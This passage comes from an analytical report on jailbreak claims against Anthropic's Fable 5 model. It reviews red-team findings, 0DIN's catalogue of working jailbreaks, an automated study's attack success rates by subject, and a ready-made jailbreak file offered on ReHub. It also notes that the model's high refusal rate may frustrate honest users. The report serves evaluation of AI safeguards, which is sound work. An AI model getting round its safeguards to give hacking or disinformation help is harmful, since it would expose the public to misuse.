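The security writer Bruce Schneier was much harsher. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) describes Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of Mythos, with guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and concludes that "that restriction was bypassed within days." He is right that the guardrails failed if the test is whether any bypass exists. AISI found one within hours, and Amazon's researchers got exploit code, though unremarkable, from a model whose safeguards were supposed to block it.

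Critics can also point out that most of the reassuring evidence came from or through Anthropic. The company ran or commissioned most of the red-teaming, examined Pliny's outputs, compared Amazon's results with other models, measured the new classifier, relayed CAISI's verdict and chose to show Moussouris the report. It didn't publicly explain the precautionary "safety margin" until 30 June, and it published its full list of what the classifiers should block even later. Anthropic's conclusion that Amazon's method had reached only the margin therefore relied on a boundary that outsiders couldn't see on 12 June.

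But Anthropic had set some of its standards before the jailbreak claims appeared. In the launch post, it defined a universal jailbreak, warned that the safeguards would catch harmless requests, and said that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. The system card also included results that weakened the company's case. And some of Anthropic's claims are easy to check. If Amazon shared its test code, anyone with access to Haiku 4.5 could find out whether that weaker model writes the same exploit.

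One of Schneier's readers raised a different objection, that Pliny had needed many techniques and years of experience, so most users could never do the same. That is true of finding a jailbreak, but using one that someone else has found may not take the same skill. The ReHub post shows how quickly someone will offer a ready-made file, though nobody has established that this one worked.

### What independent testers found

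0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 before the shutdown. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Part of this drop may come from the method, because people found these jailbreaks by attacking earlier models, and a new model will tend to resist more of them. The shutdown also cut the testing short, so the count for Fable 5 may be too low.

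Hall doesn't say what kinds of harmful help the 11 jailbreaks produced or how 0DIN graded the answers. 0DIN's results don't necessarily contradict those of the partner that got no hacking help with 30 public jailbreaks, because 0DIN's successes may have been on other subjects or used methods that weren't public. Hall also blames Pliny's post for the directive, while the other accounts attribute it to Amazon's report. 0DIN sells jailbreak testing, and the article advertises it.

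A claim of a new jailbreak appeared two days after Fable 5's return. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) describes a thread on X by Vitto Rivabella, a security researcher who reported partial success after a long series of attempts. The outputs included disinformation and other potentially harmful material. Nobody had verified the claim, and the article calls it a rumour. Even if true, the claim suggests that getting past the safeguards was slow and unreliable.

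The best public numbers come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Its later version uses five AI judges and counts an attack as successful only if four of them agree. The main comparison pools the two kinds of automated attack that the researchers ran in full against Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the later Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity requests, these attacks produced four harmful answers from Fable 5 (0.28 per cent of attempts) and 134 from Opus 4.8 (9.24 per cent), with about 1,450 attempts on each model.

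Fable 5 did much worse on some other subjects. The study confirmed 620 harmful answers across all subjects and four kinds of attack. On misinformation requests, the two main attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, more often than on Opus 4.8. This helps explain how Pliny and Rivabella could post alarming outputs while the cyber safeguards held. Disinformation was fairly easy to get from Fable 5, and a screenshot of it was little evidence of whether the model would help someone hack a bank.

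Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It replied to 56.1 per cent of the attempts, against 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8, and when it did reply, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded about equally often on both models. Blocking an attack still counts as a success for the safeguards as a whole, though blocking requests may annoy honest users. The study may understate the risk because the judges saw only answers that an earlier program had flagged, and so may have missed some successful attacks. It may also overstate the risk because the tests left out some of the protections around a real product, such as account monitoring.

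FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among 1,500 combinations, which supports the same conclusion. Fable 5 is nearly absent from the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September, but this adds little evidence because attackers had little time to use it.

### The verdict on 12 June, and the verdict now

By the evening of 12 June, the evidence showed that at least one bypass existed, and Anthropic had never claimed otherwise. The evidence also supported the view that a novice would find it hard to misuse Fable 5 for hacking, because experts had needed days to get through parts of a long attack. A replay of the ReHub file could still change that conclusion. It was also unclear whether any bypass let attackers do something new, because nobody had published a test on targets that weaker models couldn't handle.

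That was a good reason to test Amazon's method and the ReHub file immediately, but it did not show that the public had gained access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The government may have known more, since nobody has disclosed what the other five companies told officials. Whether to suspend the model during the tests was a separate decision, which depended on how much harm a few days of access could do and how much the shutdown would hurt the model's users.

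Later evidence indicates that Fable 5's safeguards made it much harder to misuse for hacking than Opus 4.8, and that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing that attackers couldn't get from weaker models. No verified public evidence shows that Pliny or the ReHub member did better. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June. The largest remaining doubt concerns an attack that AISI's red team was still developing at launch and thought might eventually work on long tasks.

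This verdict covers only hacking, and it doesn't carry over to Fable 5's successors. In the automated study, the two main attacks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 across all subjects, although a different attacking model may account for some of the increase. According to its system card, Anthropic also now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it may answer the request that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test, where the researchers had to find a way around the refusal.
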